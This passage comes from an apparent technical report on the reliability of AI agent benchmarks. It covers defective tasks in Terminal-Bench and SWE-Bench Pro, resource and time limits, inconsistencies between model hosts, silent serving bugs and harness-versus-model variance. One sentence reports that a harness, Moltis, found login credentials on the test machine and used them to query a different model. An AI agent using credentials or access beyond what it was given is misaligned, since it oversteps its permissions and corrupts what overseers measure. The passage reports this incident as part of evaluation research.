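On many other tasks the repair made little difference. In version 2.0, 13 of the 28 tasks had pass rates of 15% or less. After the repairs, pass rates rose above 50% on five of those 13 but stayed below 20% on six, so most failures on those six probably had other causes. Five of the 28, including one of those six, needed a repair only to the reference solution, which had stopped working because something outside the benchmark had changed. Agents' pass rates on these five stayed the same or fell. Attributing every failure on a defective task to the benchmark would therefore exaggerate the effect of defects. By the single-change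 test, a defect caused a failure if the same system would have passed the corrected task.

Two auditing agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, agreed fairly well on the main type of defect, with a kappa of 0.80. Cheaper models agreed less well on whether a task had a defect at all (0.55 to 0.77) and poorly on whether an outside dependency had changed (0.21 to 0.41).

Against the final list of repairs, the workflow had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures are consistent with the workflow flagging 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that needed repair. Buchanan and colleagues point out that the workflow had helped to produce the list, so this was not an independent test of its ability to find defects.

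They also tested the workflow on 34 randomly chosen tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from other benchmarks, and people reviewed all 34. The workflow flagged 14 tasks, of which 12 were defective, a precision of 86%. It missed a wrong reference answer, a grader whose verdict varied between runs, and a question with two plausible answers. An auditor would need subject knowledge or repeated grading to find defects like these.

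Defects can distort cost comparisons as well as scores. Buchanan and colleagues found that, on the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the tokens in failed runs went to work that was confirmed as solvable in version 2.1. Any score also needs the benchmark's version number, because Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* is now marked as archived and Terminal-Bench's current instructions use version 4.0.0.

### How many SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken?

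SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks that involve longer changes to real software projects. Two teams audited it in 2026 and published very different figures.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, a total of 480 (66%). The table counts each task once, under the defect its main edit addressed.

| Defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
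| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grader or environment defect | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

Two audits found many of the suspected defects. In the first, a model compared each instruction with the tests and reference solution without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. This audit flagged 161 tasks.

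For the second, the *failure audit*, Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in two harnesses. A judge model read the transcript, the agent's code changes, the grader's log and the tests for each failure, and attributed it to either the model or the task. It attributed a failure to the task when the tests had rejected a solution that followed a reasonable reading of the instruction. In one task, the agent had to list installed macOS applications. Two of the four configurations followed the instruction and reported an application as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The failure audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first audit had missed.

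Twenty-three engineers reviewed all 200 flagged tasks in 404 hours, about two hours per task, and rejected the flags on 45. Of the rejected flags, 26 were for instructions suspected of giving away the solution. Dan and colleagues do not give a separate rejection rate for the failure audit, but overall, more than a fifth of the flagged tasks did not have the suspected defect. A person should therefore confirm a judge model's "task defect" label before it is included in a breakdown.

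Most of the repairs came from a final review of the whole benchmark, which led to edits in another 340 tasks. In 223 of these, the only task-specific changes were to the grading files. For instance, some scripts had run a whole project's tests when only one package was relevant.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. An automatic filter selected 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated each one by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher then made the final judgement, labelling 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each selected task, and 249 (34.1%) were labelled broken.

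The two figures differ mainly because OpenAI counted tasks that reviewers judged to be broken, while Dan and colleagues counted every task that they removed or whose own files they changed, including 15 whose instructions they edited without fixing any defect. A script that runs too many tests is worth correcting, but it may never have changed a grade. The first four rows of the table alone total 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI's main categories do not include instructions that give away the solution, and OpenAI reviewed in depth only the tasks that its filter had selected. The figure of 200 in both studies is also a coincidence, since OpenAI had judged its 200 tasks to be broken, while Dan and colleagues' 200 were still awaiting review.

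Neither percentage is the share of failures caused by defects. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the old version had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. A model can pass a broken task if the tests are too weak or if it guesses a requirement that the instruction omits. The highest possible score can therefore be higher than 100% minus the share of broken tasks.

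On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%), and at least one system solved each task. A remaining defect in just one of the four tasks Opus 5 failed would account for a quarter of its failures, so someone should still read all four before calling them model errors.

### Four checks, in order

Few evaluators have 404 hours of engineers' time available. But they can start by running scripted checks on every task, then have people review only the tasks that still look suspicious.

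The first check is to run the reference solution in the same container and under the same limits that the agents had. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task because it shows that the task is solvable and the graders work. In Dan and colleagues' audit, one task's container lacked a program that a test needed, so the grader recorded a failure without the test having run. Running the reference solution exposes this immediately. It should run several times, because in another 16 tasks the grader required a whole file of tests to pass, and one unreliable test could fail a correct solution. It should also be rerun before each new evaluation. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check to find changes in outside dependencies because the cheaper auditor models were poor at recognising them.

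If the reference solution fails, something in the benchmark needs repair, but the agents may still have failed because of their own errors, as in the five Terminal-Bench tasks with outdated reference solutions. A task can also be faulty when its reference solution passes. The reference solution for the type-hints problem passes because it contains the function name that the tests look for.

The second check is to submit an empty solution, which should fail. Together, the two checks show that the grade depends on the work submitted. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the reference solution passes every task and the empty one fails every task. In some benchmarks, such as Lin and colleagues' benchmark of refunds and similar actions, doing nothing can be correct, so the evaluator has to note which tasks an empty solution should pass.

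The next step is to read the failures that strong systems share, starting with tasks that none of them passed. Anthropic advises that a 0% pass rate over many attempts by frontier models usually indicates a broken task. Dan and colleagues' results support this. Of 27 repaired instructions they examined, 18 belonged to tasks that every earlier configuration had failed, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. The other nine belonged to tasks that some configurations had passed, so reading only universal failures would have missed those defects.

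The reader should check whether the rejected solution follows the instruction and whether different systems failed the same test. If several independent solutions fail because the test requires an exact name or value that the instruction never mentions, the test is probably at fault. If they fail in different ways, the task may simply be hard. Strong models can also share a real weakness, so a shared failure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the test is wrong.

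The last check is to have someone solve the task from its text alone, without seeing the reference solution or the tests. Dan and colleagues used this check on instructions that engineers had rewritten in response to the audits. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, implemented the new instruction, and the team kept the edit only if the implementation passed the hidden tests. This takes a lot of work, but it finds assumptions that the task's author did not notice. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) explains that reference programs usually come from existing code and are fairly complete, so most of the gaps are in the instructions.

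A person is a better test subject than a model for checking whether an instruction is complete, because a model may already know something the instruction leaves out. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. If nobody has time to solve a task, two experts can at least read it and independently judge the same few solutions. If they disagree about which should pass, the instruction is too vague.

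Graders can also pass runs that should have failed. The audit in *Veritas* (2026) found that graders were too lenient more often than too strict, so evaluators should review a sample of passed runs as well as failed ones.

### Repairing the task and its results

When an instruction and a test disagree, maintainers can change either one. Buchanan and colleagues more often relaxed the test, because telling agents what the grader expects can give away part of the solution. Dan and colleagues changed instructions and did not weaken tests to fit them, arguing that weaker tests would change what the benchmark measures. When the tests were at fault, they usually removed the task.

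The better choice depends on whether the missing requirement is a real part of the job. In one Terminal-Bench task, query-optimize, the grader required the database file to stay exactly as it was. That is reasonable to ask of someone improving a query, and Buchanan and colleagues added it to the instruction. When the missing requirement is an arbitrary function name, a test that accepts any name would measure the skill better.

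The type of repair also determines whether old runs are still usable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two repairs. In one problem the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, and five model configurations gained a correct answer. In the other, models had been answering the wrong question because the problem statement contained an error. Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10% on the benchmark, and only two configurations solved the corrected problem.

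The same distinction applies to agents if the evaluator saved their final files. In the old SWE-Bench Pro, 44 runs failed because the agent had edited a file that the grader also needed to change, so the grader could not apply its tests. Regrading the saved code would be enough to correct those results. If the instruction changes, the agent has to redo the task because it might now build something different.

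In a breakdown by cause, a failure that passes after regrading moves from "model error" to "task defect", while one that still fails keeps its original label. If the repair changed the instruction, the evaluator should compare several runs on each version. If nobody can repair the task, a reader can judge whether the agent's work met the instruction as written, and classify the failure as undetermined if that is unclear.

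## Measuring the effect of the execution environment

Even when the tasks are sound, the machines and servers affect which attempts succeed. To measure this effect, an evaluator has to change the environment and run the benchmark again. Counting crashed runs is simpler, but it can overstate the effect because many of those runs would have failed anyway. It can also understate the effect, because a tight resource limit can make a good strategy fail without crashing the run, and a faulty model server can return worse answers without an error message.

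### Six resource settings

In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how the execution environment affects benchmark scores. Its engineers were setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0 on their own cluster when they noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The problem came from how the cluster enforced each task's recommended memory and processor power. Container software has separate settings for the *guaranteed allocation*, which it reserves in advance, and the *kill threshold*, the level of use at which it stops the container. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended amount for both, so a compiler that briefly needed 4.1 GB on a task with 4 GB of memory could end the run, even if the machine had plenty to spare. The official leaderboard ran on another company's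 containers, which tolerated brief overuse.

The engineers then ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Anthropic gives figures for three of them.

| Resources, relative to the recommended amount | Infrastructure error rate | Score, compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1×, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
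| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the resources removed almost two thirds of the infrastructure errors, but the score barely changed. Anthropic says this is because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, since the agent was not on its way to a correct solution when it hit the limit. The averages alone don't prove this, because a gain of 2 points from an extra 3.7% of runs is also consistent with about half of the rescued runs passing. Anthropic also says it observed the pattern in the data, which is better evidence than the averages.

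Above three times the recommended resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that stopped crashing had passed, about 2 points of that gain must have come from runs that had not been crashing. With more resources, agents could install large packages, start resource-intensive processes and run test suites that need a lot of memory. The Bayesian-network task described earlier, bn-fit-modify, is one example.

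The share of runs that crash therefore doesn't measure how many points are lost to the environment. Removing the cap added 6 points, close to the 5.8% error rate, but the match is a coincidence because much of the gain came from new strategies rather than from preventing crashes. At the middle setting, only 2.1% of runs broke, yet the cap still lowered the score by almost 4 points.

These estimates are imprecise. A difference of 2 points with a p-value of 0.40 has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to +7. Tripling the resources may have had no effect, or it may have added several points. If each setting had a similar number of runs, the rise from tripled resources to no cap would not be significant by itself either. The 6-point difference between the extremes is better supported, but the point where extra resources start to raise scores is uncertain.

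Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction with other Claude models, though its size varied. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, as one would expect, because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources. The engineers ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory levels, and the score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the memory.

The repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 give some independent support for treating crashes separately from scores. Buchanan and colleagues changed only the memory limit on two tasks where it had been too low. The average pass rate rose from 8.3% to 10.0% on one and from 15.0% to 18.3% on the other, so most failures on these tasks had other causes. On compile-compcert, they changed the container and the number of processors but not the memory, and the pass rate rose from 45.0% to 48.3%. Anthropic, by contrast, saw a significant improvement on that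 task with more memory. An evaluator who wants to know which resource matters has to vary each one separately.

More of one resource can also cause a shortage of another. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier set of repairs by the AI company Z.ai, which adapted all 89 containers to work with Claude Code. On one task, Z.ai reduced the number of processor cores visible to the agent, because programs had been starting one build job per core and running out of memory. Z.ai also installed a small system package because the harness had been crashing without it. It reported that its environment changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. But this gain depends on the harness as well as the machine, since another harness might not have needed the missing package.

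### Longer time limits

Time limits end far more runs than memory limits do. Timeouts make up a large share of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but that share leaves out runs with other infrastructure failures, about 27% of the total. It also does not show how many of the timed-out runs would have passed with more time.

Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit to as much as 32 times the default for some of their systems. A task with a 30-minute limit would then allow 16 hours, although an agent can stop as soon as it finishes. At the default limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2. The longer limit closed most of that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

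Terminus-2 could therefore reach nearly as many solutions but needed more time. If the question is what GPT-5.4 can do with either harness, the 20-point gap is mostly an effect of the clock. It is still real for a customer who needs the work done within the default limit. (Harnesses differ in much more than speed, and comparing them properly needs a separate experiment.)

Extra time did not eliminate all failures. Buchanan and colleagues also measured the share of tasks each system solved at least once over several attempts. For small open models such as Gemma 4 31B, this share levelled off well below that of the strongest systems. GLM 5.1 and GPT-5.4 both eventually solved a large share, but GLM 5.1 needed much less time, so a short limit favours it. For most systems, hardly any timeouts remained at the longest limit, so the remaining failures must have had other causes. The small Qwen 3.5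 models still had some timeouts, so their limit may have been too short.

Running the whole benchmark at every possible limit would be expensive, but an evaluator can get most of the same information from one set of long runs. If run $i$ finishes after time $T_i$, the estimated pass rate at a shorter limit $L$ is

$$S(L)=\frac{\text{number of runs that passed with } T_i\le L}{\text{number of runs}}.$$

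This slightly underestimates the score if some runs had produced a correct result before the agent stopped. It also assumes that the agent would work the same way under both limits, which is reasonable if the agent isn't told its time limit but less so if the prompt states it.

### Where the time went

A longer limit can show that a system was slow, but it can't show whether the model, the harness or the server was responsible. For that, the evaluator needs to break down the time. Leaving out small delays in the harness itself, a run with $n$ replies takes

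$$T=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(w_t+\frac{k_t}{v_t}+e_t\right).$$

Here $w_t$ is the wait before reply $t$ begins, $k_t$ is the reply's length in tokens, $v_t$ is the server's speed in tokens per second, and $e_t$ is the time spent running the model's commands.

Suppose an agent with a 30-minute limit times out after 60 replies of 600 tokens each, and other delays are negligible. If the server produced 20 tokens per second, each reply took 30 seconds. At a normal speed of 60 tokens per second, the same replies would have taken 10 minutes and left 20 minutes for more work. The server is then a likely cause of the timeout, although only a rerun can show whether the agent would have passed. If the server ran at its normal speed but the model wrote 1,800 tokens per reply, the run would also take 30 minutes, but the cause would be the model's wordiness or the reasoning setting that the workflow designer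 chose.

The other terms are harder to assign. A long wait can come from a busy server or from a harness that sends very long prompts. Slow commands can come from an overloaded machine or from an agent that chose an inefficient method. The number of replies depends on the model's plan and on whether the harness lets it run several commands at once. The comparison of Codex with Terminus-2 used the same model, provider and reasoning setting, so the harness is the best explanation for the difference in speed, unless the server was slower during one set of runs.

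*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports on OpenAI's investigation of complaints that Codex tasks were taking much longer than expected. Users blamed the servers, but measured delays had improved over time, and the model was at least partly responsible. In some sessions, GPT-5-Codex, which the developers had trained to be persistent, was retrying commands and allowing more time for each attempt. The developers also found server delays they could reduce, including an unnecessary 50 milliseconds on some requests, which would add only 5 seconds to a run with 100 such requests.

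Sometimes the server is clearly the cause of slow runs. OpenAI once traced slow performance in Codex to a configuration error. Another notice, OpenAI's *Increased latency for Codex compaction for a subset of users* (2026), describes an incident on the night of June 3 that affected *compaction*, the step that shortens a long conversation. The incident ended 100 minutes after OpenAI identified it. An evaluator can compare the times of slow runs with such notices, but the evaluator's own log of $w_t$ and $v_t$ is better evidence, because an incident that affects only some users may not have affected the benchmark.

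### One model on many servers

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so an evaluator can measure the server's effect directly by sending the same questions to different hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes an early comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and hosts. The company ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 32 times on each host, using problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics exam. Most hosts had a median score of 93.3%, but Amazon's was 83.3%, Microsoft Azure's was 80.0% and CompactifAI's was 36.7%. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, which probably explains its low score.

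Azure's problem was less visible. The test requested high reasoning, but Azure was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, that ignored the setting and used medium reasoning for every request. The replies looked normal and gave no indication that the setting was wrong. Microsoft corrected the fault, and within days Azure's median was also 93.3%. The weights were the same before and after, so the missing 13.3 points were due to an infrastructure error.

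Artificial Analysis (2026) has since turned this kind of comparison into a regular index. For each model, it runs the official weights on its own machines with the developer's recommended settings, then expresses each host's accuracy as a percentage of that reference. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks run 3 times, 250 hard exam questions run 10 times, and 25 questions about long documents run 25 times. The three scores have equal weight. A host counts as different from the reference only if its 95% confidence interval, which includes the uncertainty in the reference, excludes 100%.

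The tests uncovered several distinct faults:

- Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning, and the strictest of them scored half the reference or less on the exam questions.
- Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b handled tool calls badly and scored 22% on the tool-calling tasks, compared with 37% for the reference.
- Some gave far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested level.
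- Some accepted less text than the long documents required.

Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, so large differences are avoidable. The worst hosts of the other two models produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference, so an evaluator can compare a host's average reply length with that of a trusted server before paying for a full benchmark.

Accuracy, speed and reliability can vary independently. The table shows late-2026 data for six of the 15 hosts in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The times are averages for the tasks in the company's general index of model ability.

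| Host | Accuracy, relative to the reference | Minutes per task | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | 100% | 4.9 | 0.0% |
| CoreWeave | 100% | 11.0 | 11.9% |
| DeepInfra | 98% | 86.0 | 31.6% |
| Cerebras | 92% | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Together AI | 81% | 16.6 | 7.3% |
| Google Vertex | 78% | 6.3 | 0.0% |

Google Vertex had the lowest accuracy of all 15 hosts but failed no requests, so counting errors would not have revealed the problem. DeepInfra failed almost a third of its requests but was nearly as accurate as the reference. On a benchmark with no time limit and enough retries, a model hosted there might still score well. Cerebras was about 95 times faster than DeepInfra, so with a 30-minute limit, many agents that would finish easily on Cerebras would time out on DeepInfra.

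These results can go out of date quickly. Amazon was near the bottom of the 2025 comparison, but its accuracy on the newer tests was 104% of the reference. Evaluators should check the host around the time of the benchmark rather than rely on an old ranking. They should also separate their own mistakes from the host's. For instance, Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* excludes from its reliability figures requests that failed because of an invalid key, exhausted credit or a fault in the company's own test environment.

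Developers of open models have built similar checks. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, investigated reports of odd benchmark scores and traced many to wrong sampling settings. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it then made its own API enforce the right settings, but differences between its API and other hosts remained widespread. Requesting the wrong temperature is a workflow error on the evaluator's part, while a host that ignores a correct request causes an infrastructure error.

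Moonshot's checks include long mathematics problems, which can expose faults that short questions could miss, such as errors in the server's memory of earlier tokens or damage from storing the model's weights at lower precision. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. A separate check for tool calls sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's API, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. In one such test, Moonshot's API made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 replies without a formatting error. The same model performed so badly on a default vLLM installation that vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* calls the result "broken".

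### Faults that leave no error message

Only the developer can run a reference copy of a closed model, so evaluators depend heavily on the developer to find serving faults. Developers can miss these faults too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally made the servers choose very unlikely tokens, which produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. Anyone reading the transcript would probably have blamed the model for these errors. The third, a compiler fault, could remove the most likely next token from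 consideration. It was especially hard to reproduce because it came and went with unrelated changes, such as whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The effect on a benchmark depends on how the bad replies are spread out. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a run with 100 requests has a 55% chance of at least one bad reply ($1-0.992^{100}$), and the agent may well recover from it. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. In the extreme case, only 0.8% of runs would be affected, but every reply in them would come from the wrong server. Average accuracy might hardly change in either case.

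Tibo's investigation of Codex found several smaller faults but no single large one that explained the complaints. OpenAI tested each type of hardware separately and removed some older machines that performed slightly worse. A bug in how the system restricted the model's choice of tokens made some answers switch language mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The software was also adding two extra line breaks around the description of the tools, which OpenAI concluded made no difference.

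Similar symptoms can have a cause outside the servers. When users again complained about Claude Code in early 2026, Anthropic found that the API and model servers were unaffected. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that three changes to the software around the model caused the problems, one of which lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Azure's old server had also reduced reasoning effort to medium, but it did so by ignoring the evaluator's request for high. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by logging the exact request settings, though the model's replies might look the same.

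For a closed model, an evaluator can at least run a small set of fixed questions before, during and after the benchmark, and spread the main runs over several days. The questions should include tool calls and long answers, since these expose more faults than short factual replies. A sudden drop in accuracy or reply length is a reason to stop and investigate. Small sets will still miss rare faults. If 1% of requests go to a server with half the normal accuracy, average accuracy falls by only 0.5% of its normal value, and detecting that would take a very large number of questions.

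### Calibrating the limits

Evaluators can rarely remove the environment's influence on scores, but they can choose resource limits that keep it small. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed allocation and a higher kill threshold, set so that scores at the two levels agree within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a threshold of three times the recommended resources, but other benchmarks will need a different multiple.

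A practical way to choose it is as follows.

1. Set the lower level so that the reference solution and the tests run reliably.
2. Run a few attempts at each task with generous limits, and log peak memory, processor use and time.
3. Decide how large a change in the score would be acceptable, such as 3 points.
4. Run the benchmark at the lower level and at one or more higher levels, with the same model, harness and model server. Alternate between the levels so that busy periods on the server affect them equally.
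5. Choose a kill threshold at which infrastructure errors are rare and the score differs from the lower level by less than the acceptable amount.
6. Repeat the comparison with a model that tends to use different strategies, because the first model may never use the resources that the second one needs.

If the logs from step 2 show that every generous run of a task stayed below the lower memory level, that level would probably not have changed any of those runs, and the evaluator can concentrate on the other tasks. Programs that adjust to the number of available processors, like the build jobs that Z.ai had to restrict, are an exception.

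"Within noise" is a risky criterion by itself, because a small experiment has so much noise that almost any two levels will seem to agree. The evaluator should check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the acceptable range. With $N$ tasks and $k$ runs per task at each level, the interval is approximately

$$d\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{2v}{Nk}},$$

where $d$ is the observed difference and $v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the tasks, with $p$ the pass rate on each task. Suppose that $N=89$, $v=0.10$ and the score is half a point higher at the higher level. With 5 runs per task, the interval runs from −3.7 to +4.7 points, so a change of more than 3 points is still possible. With 20 runs per task it narrows to between −1.6 and +2.6, and the evaluator can accept the band. This requires 3,560 runs for one pair of settings.

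Buchanan and colleagues decided against tuning the limits of each Terminal-Bench task in this way, because it would take repeated experiments and involve more subjective choices. Their rule sets each limit at 1.5 times what the reference solution needs, which takes less work and is easier to audit. It ensures that the reference solution fits within the limits, but other valid solutions may not. Evaluators who can't do a full calibration could use this rule and then test a few resource levels on the tasks that came closest to a limit.

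The time limit needs to be calibrated separately, because one long enough for even the slowest system to finish may be far longer than any user would wait. Publishing scores at two or three limits is often more useful than looking for a single limit that suits every system.

The published result should state the guaranteed allocation, the kill threshold, the time limit, the container provider and the number of runs that shared a machine. It should also state the model's host, the dates, the requested reasoning level, any limit on reply length, and the error rate and score at each level tested. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic's reported Terminal-Bench score for Claude Opus 4.6 came from 5 to 15 runs per task, in batches at different times, with the recommended resources guaranteed and a ceiling of three times that amount. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of any lead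 smaller than 3 points when the two systems' settings are unknown or do not match.

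## Measuring the effect of prompts and workflow

An evaluator who holds the machines, servers and time limits constant can change the harness and measure the effect on the score. Researchers have done this on several benchmarks. Some report that the harness matters several times as much as the model, and others that it hardly matters. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses they compared and how they divided the variation in scores between model and harness.

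### Three designs on one grid

Suppose a company has an old and a new model, and an old and a new harness. It runs all four combinations on the same tasks.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 56% |
| New model | 54% | 64% |

A *fixed-harness comparison* uses the scores in one column. The new model leads by 4 points in the old harness and by 8 points in the new one. Each figure is correct for its own harness, but neither shows what the lead would be in a third.

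Swapping the harness while keeping the model fixed uses only one row of the table. The new harness adds 6 points to the old model's score and 10 to the new model's. Testing only the old model would show that the new harness helps it, but not how much the harness would help another model or whether the choice of harness matters more than the choice of model.

A *factorial comparison* uses the whole grid. It shows the effects of both the model and the harness, and that the new harness adds 4 more points with the new model than with the old one. The effect of the harness therefore depends on the model, which is called an *interaction*. The conclusions apply only to the models and harnesses in the grid.

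Many leaderboards use none of these designs. In their main results, for example, Dan and colleagues ran most Claude models in Claude Code, most GPT models in Codex and the others in mini-SWE-agent. They therefore report scores for systems, which is the right way to read them. Someone who takes such a table as a ranking of models is in effect comparing the 50% with the 64%. (How to divide that 14-point gain between the model and the harness is a separate problem.)

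A factorial comparison can be cheap. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues ran every combination of three models and three harnesses twice on each of 100 coding tasks. The 1,800 runs cost about $216 in total.

### Why a minimal harness is still a harness

Evaluators comparing models often choose a very small harness, hoping it will be neutral. A popular choice, Mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and by default stops any command after 30 seconds, so the model has to run a long test suite in the background and wait. Dan and colleagues found that two strong models did about as well under this rule as in harnesses with more tools and no such limit, so the small harness was probably fair to them. Evaluators could not have known this from the harness's size without running the experiment.

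A harness's default settings can cause more serious errors. In *MedicalHarness*, the ZeroClaw harness removed the list of tools from the prompt after about 11 rounds of tool use, and OpenClaw's output limit cut off tool calls on 15 of the 32 medical calculation tasks. The researchers raised both limits before comparing the harnesses.

A harness can also do so much of a task that the choice of model barely affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the result. The original harness itself retried failed requests, fetched each page of records, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. On one task, seven models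 submitted identical data.

The researchers then gave those steps to the models and graded the submissions against the true records. Four of the seven models scored 1.0 on the same task, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and the other two scored 0. However, this version also tested whether the models could copy out every cleaned record in their submissions. Leaving all the work to the model is also a design choice that can affect scores. Llama-3.3-70B could fetch most of the rows in an intermediate version, where the harness wrote the final file, but it submitted nothing usable when it had to do everything.

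### Splitting the variation in scores

To measure the effect of a harness, an evaluator first has to define what belongs to it. *MedicalHarness* represents a harness as three procedures, $h=(C_h,U_h,T_h)$. At step $t$, the system is in a state $s_t$, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. $C_h$ turns this state into the text that the model sees, $c_t=C_h(s_t)$. The model $m$ samples a reply $a_t$ from its distribution $\pi_m(\cdot\mid c_t)$. $U_h$ then carries out the reply in task $x$, which produces an observation $o_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. These steps repeat while $T_h(s_t)=0$.

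Under this definition, the harness includes prompts, tool formats, retries and output limits. The researchers kept the model's weights, the server, the context window and the one-hour time limit the same within each comparison because these are not part of the harness. They also checked that each harness sent its requests to the model under test. They excluded one harness, Moltis, because it had found login credentials on the machine and was using them to get answers from a different model.

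Let $\bar y_{mh\sigma}$ be the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on repetition $\sigma$. The paper splits it into five parts:

$$\bar y_{mh\sigma}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies from that mean, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the harness. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is what remains of a model-harness pair's average after subtracting these three terms. The last term is the difference between one repetition and the pair's average.

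With $M$ models, $H$ harnesses and $S$ repetitions, the sums of squares are

$$SS_M=HS\sum_m\alpha_m^2,\quad SS_H=MS\sum_h\beta_h^2,\quad SS_{MH}=S\sum_{m,h}\gamma_{mh}^2,\quad SS_E=\sum_{m,h,\sigma}\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}^2.$$

If every pair has the same number of repetitions, these add up to the total variation $SS_T$. The paper defines the *harness share* as $(SS_H+SS_{MH})/SS_T$.

The four cells of the grid have a mean of 56%. The two models average 53% and 59%, so each is 3 points from the mean, and $SS_M=4\times3^2=36$. The harnesses average 52% and 60%, which gives $SS_H=4\times4^2=64$. If the two effects added up, the old model in the old harness would score $56-3-4=49\%$. It scored 50%, and the other three cells also differ from their predictions by one point, so $SS_{MH}=4$. The total is 104, and the harness share, including the interaction, is $(64+4)/104=65\%$.

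This definition assigns the interaction to the harness. One could equally assign it to the model, which would leave the harness with 62%, so it is better to publish all the terms.

Zhang and colleagues use a related measure. They average each model's variance across harnesses, then average each harness's variance across models. On the grid, these averages are 17 and 10, a ratio of 1.7. As *MedicalHarness* proves, the interaction enters both averages equally, so the ratio is above 1 exactly when $SS_H$ is larger than $SS_M$.

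The grid calculation treats the four percentages as exact. If each came from one run on each of 100 tasks and had a standard error of about 3.2 points, chance would add about 10 ($3.2^2$) on average to each of the three sums of squares. An interaction of 4 could then easily be due to chance, and even the 6-point difference between the models would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. With ten runs per task, chance would add only about 1.

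### The case that the harness matters more

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. The harness supplies all the text a model receives, including any record of earlier requests. When a command fails, the harness determines whether the model gets a clear error message, a confusing one or none at all. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't correct one if the harness has removed the evidence. This can decide the outcome of a task with a hundred steps, though it makes little difference on a single question.

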